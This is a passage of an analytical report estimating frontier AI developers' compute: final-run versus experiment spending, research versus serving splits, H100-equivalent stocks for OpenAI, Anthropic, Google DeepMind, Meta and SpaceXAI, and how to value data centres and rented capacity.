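These are shares of spending, and a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs, whereas engineers prepare a final run to keep the hardware busy. If OpenAI's final runs reached 30% utilisation and everything else only 15%, then 9.6% of the spending produced about 18% of the FLOP. Final runs would still account for a minority of the computation, but applying the 9.6% figure to FLOP would overstate how much went into research.

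MiniMax's share of final runs depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. If the other models cost about $17 million, the share would range from 16% to 48% across the interval for Hailuo 02's cost.

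The 12.2% understates the share of research computing that went to final runs for the company's other models, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts Hailuo's experiments in the total. If Hailuo's share of research computing matched its share of revenue, the other models had a research budget of about $95 million, and their final runs took 18% of it.

MiniMax's total is also in some doubt. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown, also from the listing documents, gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. Unless the two figures cover different spending, this leaves none for the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the twelve months, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of the total.

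Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing services. The company also owns and leases some equipment, and its prospectus does not separately report spending on the machines used for research. Denain and Wu's calculation puts a rental price on all the computation in the final runs, whoever owned the chips. The final runs' true share is therefore probably below 12.3%. If Z.ai's own machines added $40 million to its research costs, for example, the share would be about 10%. Denain and Wu think most of its research ran on outside services, so the correction is unlikely to be large.

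The assumed delay of one quarter could matter more. Epoch AI's breakdown gives Z.ai $183 million of research computing for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. Because spending grew so fast, moving the period by three months changes the total substantially. We can roughly estimate the effect by spreading the spending evenly within each half-year and extending it at the same rate on either side. With no delay, the spending attributed to Z.ai's models would be about $290 million, and their final runs would make up 9% of it. With a delay of two quarters, the spending would be about $140 million and the share 19%.

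### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has many plausible directions to explore and must pay to find out which of them work at scale. A company some way behind can read the leaders' publications, pick up rumours, study how the leading models behave, or train its own model on their output (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu reason that a company in this position can skip many of the expensive experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its research spending. If so, a competitor could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost.

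MiniMax fits this prediction, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's. Separate evidence also suggests that it learned from a leader. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers.

Z.ai is also a follower, but it does not clearly fit the pattern, because its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which might be a sign of distillation. Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight, because the model could have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web.

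They conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide margins of error, cannot settle the question. MiniMax's lead over Z.ai depends on the Hailuo models, whose cost is the least certain part of the calculation. OpenAI's share also depends on one model. Without GPT-4.5, its final runs would have cost only about $90 million, less than 2% of its research spending, so the timing of a single release can greatly change the comparison.

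The companies also differ in ways unrelated to whether they follow the leaders. MiniMax earns much of its revenue from video, and the figures for the Chinese companies are mostly from 2025, when reinforcement learning was more important than in 2024. A company with little money may also run few experiments because it cannot afford more, whether or not it has learned from the leaders. And a follower that saves money on experiments might spend it on other research, so the share it spends on final runs would not rise. A better test would track more developers over several years to see whether that share goes up as they fall behind and down as they catch up.

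### Research and serving in 2025 and 2026

Developers with large businesses also spend heavily on computing for their customers. For the whole compute bill, the split between research and serving is often easier to find than the cost of the final runs:

| Developer and period | Research | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | 55% |
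| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had few customers to serve and used nearly all its computing for research. At OpenAI, spending on computing for research rose by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, but its share of total computing spending fell because spending on serving customers grew faster.

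The research figure for OpenAI in 2025 is a projection cited by Epoch AI, and the serving figure is the rest of a reported $16.3 billion cloud bill. The resulting split agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which finds that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. The two estimates are unlikely to be independent, since both rely on reported figures.

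GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's research spending had grown, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Comparing only the final runs would suggest that OpenAI was cutting back.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show costs of $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft. The headline figures do not divide the computing between research and serving. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If it kept to an even split, $25 billion would go to research, but research's share fell so quickly between 2024 and 2025 that this is little more than a guess.

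Anthropic's figures for 2025 come from *The Information*, which reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI treats this as Anthropic's spending on research computing. It derives the cost of serving the models from a reported gross margin of 40%, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service. On revenue of $4.5 billion, those costs were $2.7 billion. This calculation treats all direct costs as computing, so the true computing cost of serving may be somewhat lower.

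The research shares for OpenAI and Anthropic are not fully comparable. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon or Google sells access to Anthropic's models, so its serving costs include that computing. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. That computing may have been as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own. If OpenAI's 2025 computing bill were a quarter larger, with the increase all for serving, its research share would fall from 55% to 44%.

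Denain and Wu hoped that a stock-market listing by Anthropic would provide better data. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, on 26 October. The filing's main expense figures include a single amount for "compute and infrastructure" and do not separate research from serving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that amount for the first half of 2026.

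The filing makes the leaked total of $6.8 billion for 2025 more believable. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of that year. Reaching the leaked total would require another $2.4 billion in the last quarter, a plausible increase from about $2.0 billion in the third.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. This ratio doesn't show how much of the spending went to research. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the spending includes the training of new models. The ratio would therefore fall if Anthropic ran more experiments, even if each customer remained just as profitable.

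A margin mentioned in coverage of the filing might allow a rough estimate of research's share of the compute expense. The title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter about the prospectus, refers to a margin of 85%. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and a compute expense of $5.6 billion, or 48% of revenue. An 85% margin for that quarter would therefore have to exclude most of the compute expense, presumably the part for research. If the 85% is the margin on serving customers in the same quarter, serving cost at most $1.7 billion and research took at least $3.9 billion, or about 69% of the compute expense. That would be a higher share than in 2025, but the estimate depends on this reading of the 85%.

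Anthropic wants this kind of information to be public. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements for tracking frontier developers and includes a snapshot from inside the company.

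## Counting the stock in chips and power

A developer's yearly spending on computing does not show how many machines it has at the end of the year. No frontier developer publishes a full list of its chips, so outsiders have to count the compute stock themselves. They can trace chips from the companies that sell them, convert electrical capacity into chips, watch individual data centres, or divide a cloud bill by the price of a chip-hour.

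### Where the evidence comes from

Chip sales are the best guide to the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and the work of analysts and journalists to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold or delivered. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rougher count. It starts from Nvidia's data-centre revenue and from estimates that Microsoft and Meta each received 150,000 H100s in 2023, and concludes that production that year was probably around a million H100-equivalents.

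Sales data can also show who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and that the five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70%. But sales data are of little use for measuring the computing power of developers that rent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing power it used, and it is now part of SpaceX.

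Electrical capacity can be used to estimate a developer's stock of chips whether it owns or rents them. Companies often describe data centres in megawatts or gigawatts (a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts). Dividing that power by the power one chip needs gives the number of chips, but the estimator has to know or guess the type of chip.

Tracking data centres through satellite images and company statements works best when a developer keeps most of its machines in a few places. It can also indicate future capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes an unfinished site where OpenAI will use chips that Oracle owns, and projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028.

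A cloud bill is often all there is. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI had no power figure, but the press had reported cloud spending of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. Spending that grew so fast must have been running well above the 2024 average by December, at an estimated $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent, the stock was

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents.

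The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats these as year-end figures.

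The first difficulty is that a power figure can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses, and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a planned Anthropic campus in Louisiana that would draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing, a ratio of 1.35. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, since the industry usually quotes that figure.

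Next comes the power per chip. An H100, or the closely related H200, needs 1,275 watts with its share of the server. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 1,833 watts but calculates 2.53 times as fast. Equipment outside the servers adds about 14%:

H100 or H200: 1,275 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 watts, or 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt

GB200: 1,833 × 1.14 ≈ 2,090 watts, or 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt

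OpenAI has not said how many it has of each. Epoch AI assumes that its new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. By the end of 2025 that gives roughly 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. Together, these 2.48 chips are as fast as 4.01 H100s and need about 4,240 watts, which works out at 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. So

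1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents,

or about 1.1 million actual chips. The full model gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It comes out a little lower partly because it includes older A100s, which the shortcut ignores.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip mix. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all 1,900 megawatts had powered H100s, and 2.3 million if they had all powered GB200s. The estimate depends about as much on what OpenAI meant by its gigawatts. If it meant facility power and its sites resembled the one in Louisiana, the estimate would fall to about 1.3 million.

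The conversion also changes the growth rate:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 920 |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing power grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more computation per watt. The early figures are imprecise because OpenAI rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so its "0.2" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25.

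### Checking against the cloud bill

OpenAI's reported cloud bill offers a check that doesn't involve watts at all. It was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 bill by a price and by the hours in a year would give the average stock during 2025, which was much smaller than the stock in December. If spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $24.4 billion a year by the end of December. At $1.70 an hour, that would pay for

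$24.4 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

This matches the median from Epoch AI's spending model, which has a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The price is the weakest part of the estimate. SemiAnalysis surveyed three-year rents in August 2025 and found $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent, depending on the chip. Those prices would give 1.7 to 2.1 million.

The estimates from the bill and from power agree well for 2025 but less well for the end of 2024, when the bill implies 506,000 and power implies 384,000. The agreement also doesn't establish what OpenAI's gigawatts measure, because reading them as facility power implies 1.3 million, which is within the spending model's interval too.

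Nvidia says in its annual report that an "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through its use of cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A stock of 1.74 million would be about 13% of that total.

### Five developers at the end of 2025

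In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for the five developers that it believes had the most computing:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

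The intervals come from Monte Carlo simulations like the one Denain and Wu used for final runs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that some input ranges are guesswork. OpenAI's narrow lead over Google DeepMind could therefore easily be an error, but SpaceXAI's fifth place is fairly certain.

SpaceXAI was the easiest to count because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis. Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites and rented machines probably added about 61,000 more, for a total of about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a total of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, because the next phase of Colossus 2 may already have been partly running.

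The estimate for Anthropic relies on a figure from its rival OpenAI. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that it was ahead and put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI had no reason to overstate Anthropic's capacity, but it was guessing about another company, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, probably made up half of Anthropic's capacity. The Nvidia chips and TPUs in the other half deliver about 977 per megawatt. The average is about 865, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents for the whole fleet.

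The reported cloud bills suggest a wider gap between the two companies than the memo's power figures do. Anthropic paid 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but, according to the memo, had 74% as much power. If its spending grew smoothly, Anthropic's bill was running at about $10.8 billion a year in late December, so 1.19 million H100-equivalents would have cost about $1.03 an hour each. The same calculation for OpenAI gave $1.70, and at that price Anthropic would have had about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

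Cheaper chips are a better explanation for the difference than a late surge in Anthropic's spending, since Anthropic relies heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs. The $2.4 billion of spending implied for its last quarter is what smooth growth would give.

Data centres give a minimum for Anthropic's stock of computing power. Amazon's campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was its main or only user. A second Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably served Anthropic too. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If Anthropic used all of both Amazon sites, a total of 720,000 H100-equivalents would leave only about 50,000 for these rented chips, so the higher estimate looks more likely.

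### Chips sold but not yet running

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so the count for their laboratories starts from chip purchases. But a chip can't be used until it is installed. Nvidia and other sellers record revenue on delivery, and the buyer may be a company that only assembles servers. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. It can take much longer, as in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations by months.

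The stock is growing so quickly that an installation delay of a few months greatly reduces the share that is running. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and only about 12 million if it takes two.

Applying a single average delay to total sales can also undercount the running stock. Suppose two thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start work at once. When sales are growing fast, the chips that start at once make up most of the running stock, but an average delay would treat them as starting later.

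### How much of Google and Meta counts

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Google DeepMind shared these with Google Cloud's customers and with Google businesses such as search and advertising.

Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half isn't all lost to DeepMind, because Google Cloud also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

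3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million.

Both percentages are largely guesses. The plausible range is 20–60% for the cloud half and 40–80% for the other half.

The evidence on DeepMind's share is indirect. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and was mostly for AI research. If half of that went on computing, at a cost to Google of less than $1 per H100-equivalent-hour, DeepMind would have had around a million H100-equivalents or more for research alone. Epoch AI thinks that may be too high. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's computing. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if half went to Google Cloud and 40% to training, only 10% would be left to serve Gemini to consumers and run everything else.

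Meta has no comparable cloud business, but it needs many of its chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees. These systems are now big AI models themselves, and Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which an estimated 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models, gets 52% of the running chips, plus about 91,000 rented from cloud companies, for a total of about a million.

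In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business. That includes the recommenders but also things unrelated to AI, so the recommenders did not necessarily get most of the AI spending. If 70% of capital expenditure went on AI and 51% on the core business, the recommenders could have received as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. Analysts put the split of AI spending nearer to half and half. One firm sign of the laboratory's size is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built for frontier models in late 2024, which held about 15% of Meta's AI computing power at the time.

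### Models on a cloud company's own machines

The estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing stocks have the same mismatch as their computing bills. Anthropic's figure includes the machines that cloud companies use to run its models, while OpenAI's probably leaves out similar machines for its own models.

Epoch AI uses revenue to estimate how much of Anthropic's computing went to sales through cloud companies. Anthropic paid these companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of the sales. If they kept 20–40% of the price, the sales totaled $0.9 to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of what Anthropic earned from running models. More than half of Anthropic's computing went to research, so sales through the clouds used only about 10% of the total.

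In the published figures, OpenAI's stock is 1.5 times Anthropic's. Leaving out the cloud companies' sales on both sides makes the ratio about 1.6. Including them on both sides makes it about 1.8, with Microsoft's machines adding a quarter to OpenAI's stock. The case for leaving out Microsoft's machines became stronger in April 2026, when OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and so stopped earning anything from those machines.

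### The share of the world's computing

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running computing if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the world total is 12 million and the five's share is about 47%, allowing for the smaller fleets that Google and Meta would then have running. Epoch AI likewise concluded in May 2026 that the five probably used less than half, with OpenAI alone at 10–15%. Counting the cloud companies' own machines that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add another five percentage points.

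The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), recommender systems, image and video generation, and science. The leading developers could try to buy up this computing power too. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's stock and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They could not keep up that pace for much longer unless chip production sped up.

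AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that the world's stock of computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents, and that the two or three largest developers would each have 15–20% of it. That growth rate implies a stock of about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is between Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million running and 20 million sold.

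### Figures for 2026

The December 2025 estimates are already well out of date, but Epoch AI has made no formal forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing, and since chips keep getting cheaper relative to their speed, its stock should more than triple, to above 5 million H100-equivalents. A conversion that assumes all chips are Nvidia's also suits OpenAI less well than it did. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists AMD, Amazon and Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers and presents test results for the first chip of its own.

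In its memo, OpenAI forecast that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Parekh cites a projection of 5 gigawatts from Measured AI, a newsletter on data-centre construction. If the 5 gigawatts is IT power and the new chips are as efficient as the GB200, Anthropic would have about 5.6 million H100-equivalents. If it is facility power at the Louisiana ratio, Anthropic would have about 4 million.

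Cloud bills have become a poor guide to a developer's stock of chips because rents now vary widely. In October 2026 Google was due to start paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, several times the 2025 rates. Forlini's figure of $5.6 billion for Anthropic's second quarter would pay for about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at $1.03 an hour, but fewer than 600,000 at $4.50. The lower number is half of what Anthropic probably had six months earlier.

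Developers also rent machines to each other. Colossus 1 and 2 had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, leaving its own laboratory with about 1.1 million. The deal with Google takes away roughly another 280,000. Either side can end the agreements with Anthropic at 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), so a count may be wrong by the next quarter.

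Much of the capacity in Anthropic's contracts will take years to arrive. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, but Epoch AI notes that the target for 2026 was 1 gigawatt. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

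### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Even a perfect count in H100-equivalents would leave out differences in memory. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so it counts the same, but it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80. How fast a large model runs often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory than on how quickly it can calculate. Customers pay more for the H200, which rented for $1.60 an hour in SemiAnalysis's survey, compared with $1.30 for the H100.

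The total also doesn't show how much computing power a developer can put into one job. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were spread over many sites and several cloud companies, and no single training run could have used them all. Even within one cluster, a developer may not use every chip for one job. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 of the 100,000 H100s in its cluster.

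Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed understates how fast the newer ones are for some work. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, about twice as fast as with 8-bit numbers, and the H100 can't. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but a developer that serves its models in 4-bit form gets more than that from it.

Finally, the estimates count the machines a developer has available, and Epoch AI does not model how much of the time they run or what share of their peak speed they reach. A developer that runs a million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed does as much work as one that runs 1.33 million at 30%. That difference is larger than the 10% gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the estimates for 2025.

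## Putting a money value on the stock

Converting a count of H100-equivalents into money requires a price per unit, and several prices are defensible. Purchase cost is what the owner paid. Book value is purchase cost minus the depreciation recorded in the owner's accounts. Replacement cost is what the same computing power would cost today. These figures are nearly equal for a fleet bought last month but can easily differ by a factor of two for one that is three years old.

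Rented machines are harder to value because the developer never bought them and they appear in another company's accounts. An estimator can use either the cost of replacing them or the rent the developer has agreed to pay, and the two figures may differ widely.

### The price of a gigawatt

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical American AI data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate is for a hypothetical site that a large cloud company owns, fills with Nvidia's GB200 racks and powers from the grid. At the 2,090 watts per chip used above for OpenAI, such a site would hold about 480,000 chips in roughly 6,600 racks.

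To compare the purchase with the running costs, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly charge:

yearly charge = purchase cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly cost of money and n is the life of the asset in years. The result is the level payment that would pay off the purchase with interest by the end of its life, so it is higher than straight-line depreciation, which ignores interest. Epoch AI's charge is 24% of the price for servers and networks and 13% for the longer-lived facility. The yearly total is $8.5 billion. Taking off the running costs leaves $7.6 billion, which fits a split of the $38 billion into about $24 billion for servers and networks and $14 billion for everything else:

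$24 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 ≈ $7.6 billion.

Because the percentages are rounded, the split could be off by $2–3 billion. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for other costs. The two estimates therefore seem to differ in the cost of the hardware but not of the building. The $14 billion is mostly for construction, including the liquid cooling that dense racks need, and also covers substations and fibre connections.

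Electricity is the largest running cost. The model assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its rated power on average, that cooling and losses add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year.

Maintenance, staff, taxes and water make up the rest of the $0.9 billion. Electricity is about 7% of the full yearly cost, so a mistake about how long the chips last affects the estimate far more than a mistake about the price of power.

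The $38 billion is the cost per gigawatt of IT power. Anthropic's planned campus in Louisiana needs 1.35 watts of facility power for each watt of IT power, and at that ratio the cost is $28 billion per gigawatt of facility power. A gigawatt of IT power runs enough GB200s to equal about 1.21 million H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs roughly $31,000 with its share of the building, or $20,000 without it.

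### How long accelerators keep their value

Book value depends on the useful life the owner's accountants choose for the hardware. Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing fast. Later that year, the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by assuming long lives for chips that Nvidia replaces with newer ones every two or three years.

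The table takes the $24 billion of servers and networks in the one-gigawatt data centre as an example. Its last column assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, the rate from Cottier and colleagues.

| Years after purchase | Book value, three-year life | Book value, six-year life | Value falling 28% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 billion | $20 billion | $17.4 billion |
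| 2 | $8 billion | $16 billion | $12.6 billion |
| 3 | 0 | $12 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 4 | 0 | $8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 5 | 0 | $4 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | $3.5 billion |

If the building and its equipment last 20 years, they are still worth about $12 billion after three years. The whole data centre's book value at that point is $12 billion or $24 billion, depending only on the life chosen for the IT equipment. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion for the yearly cost also rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and drops to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

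Most real fleets are younger than the one in this example because their owners keep buying more each year. Suppose a company buys $3 billion, $6 billion, $12 billion and $24 billion of machines at the start of four successive years. At the end of the fourth year, their book value is $32 billion with a six-year life and $20 billion with a three-year life. Depreciation for that year is $7.5 billion with the six-year life and $14 billion with the three-year life. The choice of life does not change the cash the company has paid, but it has a proportionally larger effect on annual depreciation, and so on profit, than on the value of the stock, which is why investors argue about it.

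The argument for a short chip life is strongest where electricity is scarce. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 1,210 H100s. At the $1.30 per H100-equivalent-hour that SemiAnalysis found for H100s in August 2025, a gigawatt would earn $7.9 billion a year running H100s and $13.8 billion running GB200s. The extra $5.9 billion a year would pay back $24 billion of new machines in about four years. An owner that cannot get more power might therefore scrap chips that still work and make money.

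An owner with power to spare would keep an H100 running as long as its rent covered its running cost. At $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, that cost is about 15 cents an hour, so the rent could fall by almost 90% from $1.30 before it made sense to switch the chip off.

Recent prices support assuming a longer life for the chips. In 2026, SpaceX rented out Colossus 1, which consists mostly of chips from the H100's generation. Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per H100-equivalent-hour for chips that are probably newer. A three-year life looks too short in that market. But those rents reflect a shortage, and a six-year life assumes that customers will still want the chips after production has had several years to catch up with demand.

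### Replacement cost

Estimating replacement cost doesn't require choosing an accounting life, but it does require choosing whether the new machines should match the old ones' speed or their power use. If computing per dollar improves by 38% a year, matching the speed of the original $24 billion of machines would cost only $9.1 billion after three years. Buying enough new machines to use the same gigawatt of power might cost $24 billion again, but they would do 2.6 times as much computing.

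The difference matters for developers whose size is known in gigawatts. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would cost $72 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. But part of its fleet was older, so matching its 1.74 million H100-equivalents would take only about 1.44 gigawatts of GB200s, costing $55 billion. For Anthropic, the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo would cost $53 billion, while matching the estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents would cost $37 billion.

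The lower figures better measure what the two developers could do with their machines, but they are still based on Nvidia's prices. Amazon and Google presumably paid less for the self-designed chips that made up much of Anthropic's supply.

### Rent as a value

Rent can be turned into a value by adding up the future payments, with a discount for those that are further away. The invented developer from the beginning rents a cluster for $700 million a year that cost its owner $2 billion. If it has signed for three years and money costs 8% a year, the payments are worth

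$700 million ÷ 1.08 + $700 million ÷ 1.08² + $700 million ÷ 1.08³ ≈ $1.8 billion.

American accounting rules use much the same calculation for leases of more than a year. When the lease begins, the tenant records the right to use the machines as an asset and the payments it owes as a debt. But many cloud contracts are not leases, because the customer buys a quantity of computing and the provider decides which machines supply it. The customer then records no machines on its balance sheet, even if it uses as much computing as a tenant would.

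Two developers with identical access to computing can therefore show very different assets, depending on how their lawyers wrote the contracts.

### Anthropic's bills and assets

Anthropic is a good test of what "capital held" means, because it has rented nearly all its computing.

The yearly bill can be tracked by quarter using the prospectus and its first amendment, dated 2 November 2026. EconoTimes gives compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a digest of press reports, puts the increase over the first nine months at $14.4 billion, or 329%. These figures imply an expense of $18.8 billion for the nine months, including $9.8 billion in the third quarter.

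| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Expense as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $4.5 billion | about $7.2 billion | 160% |
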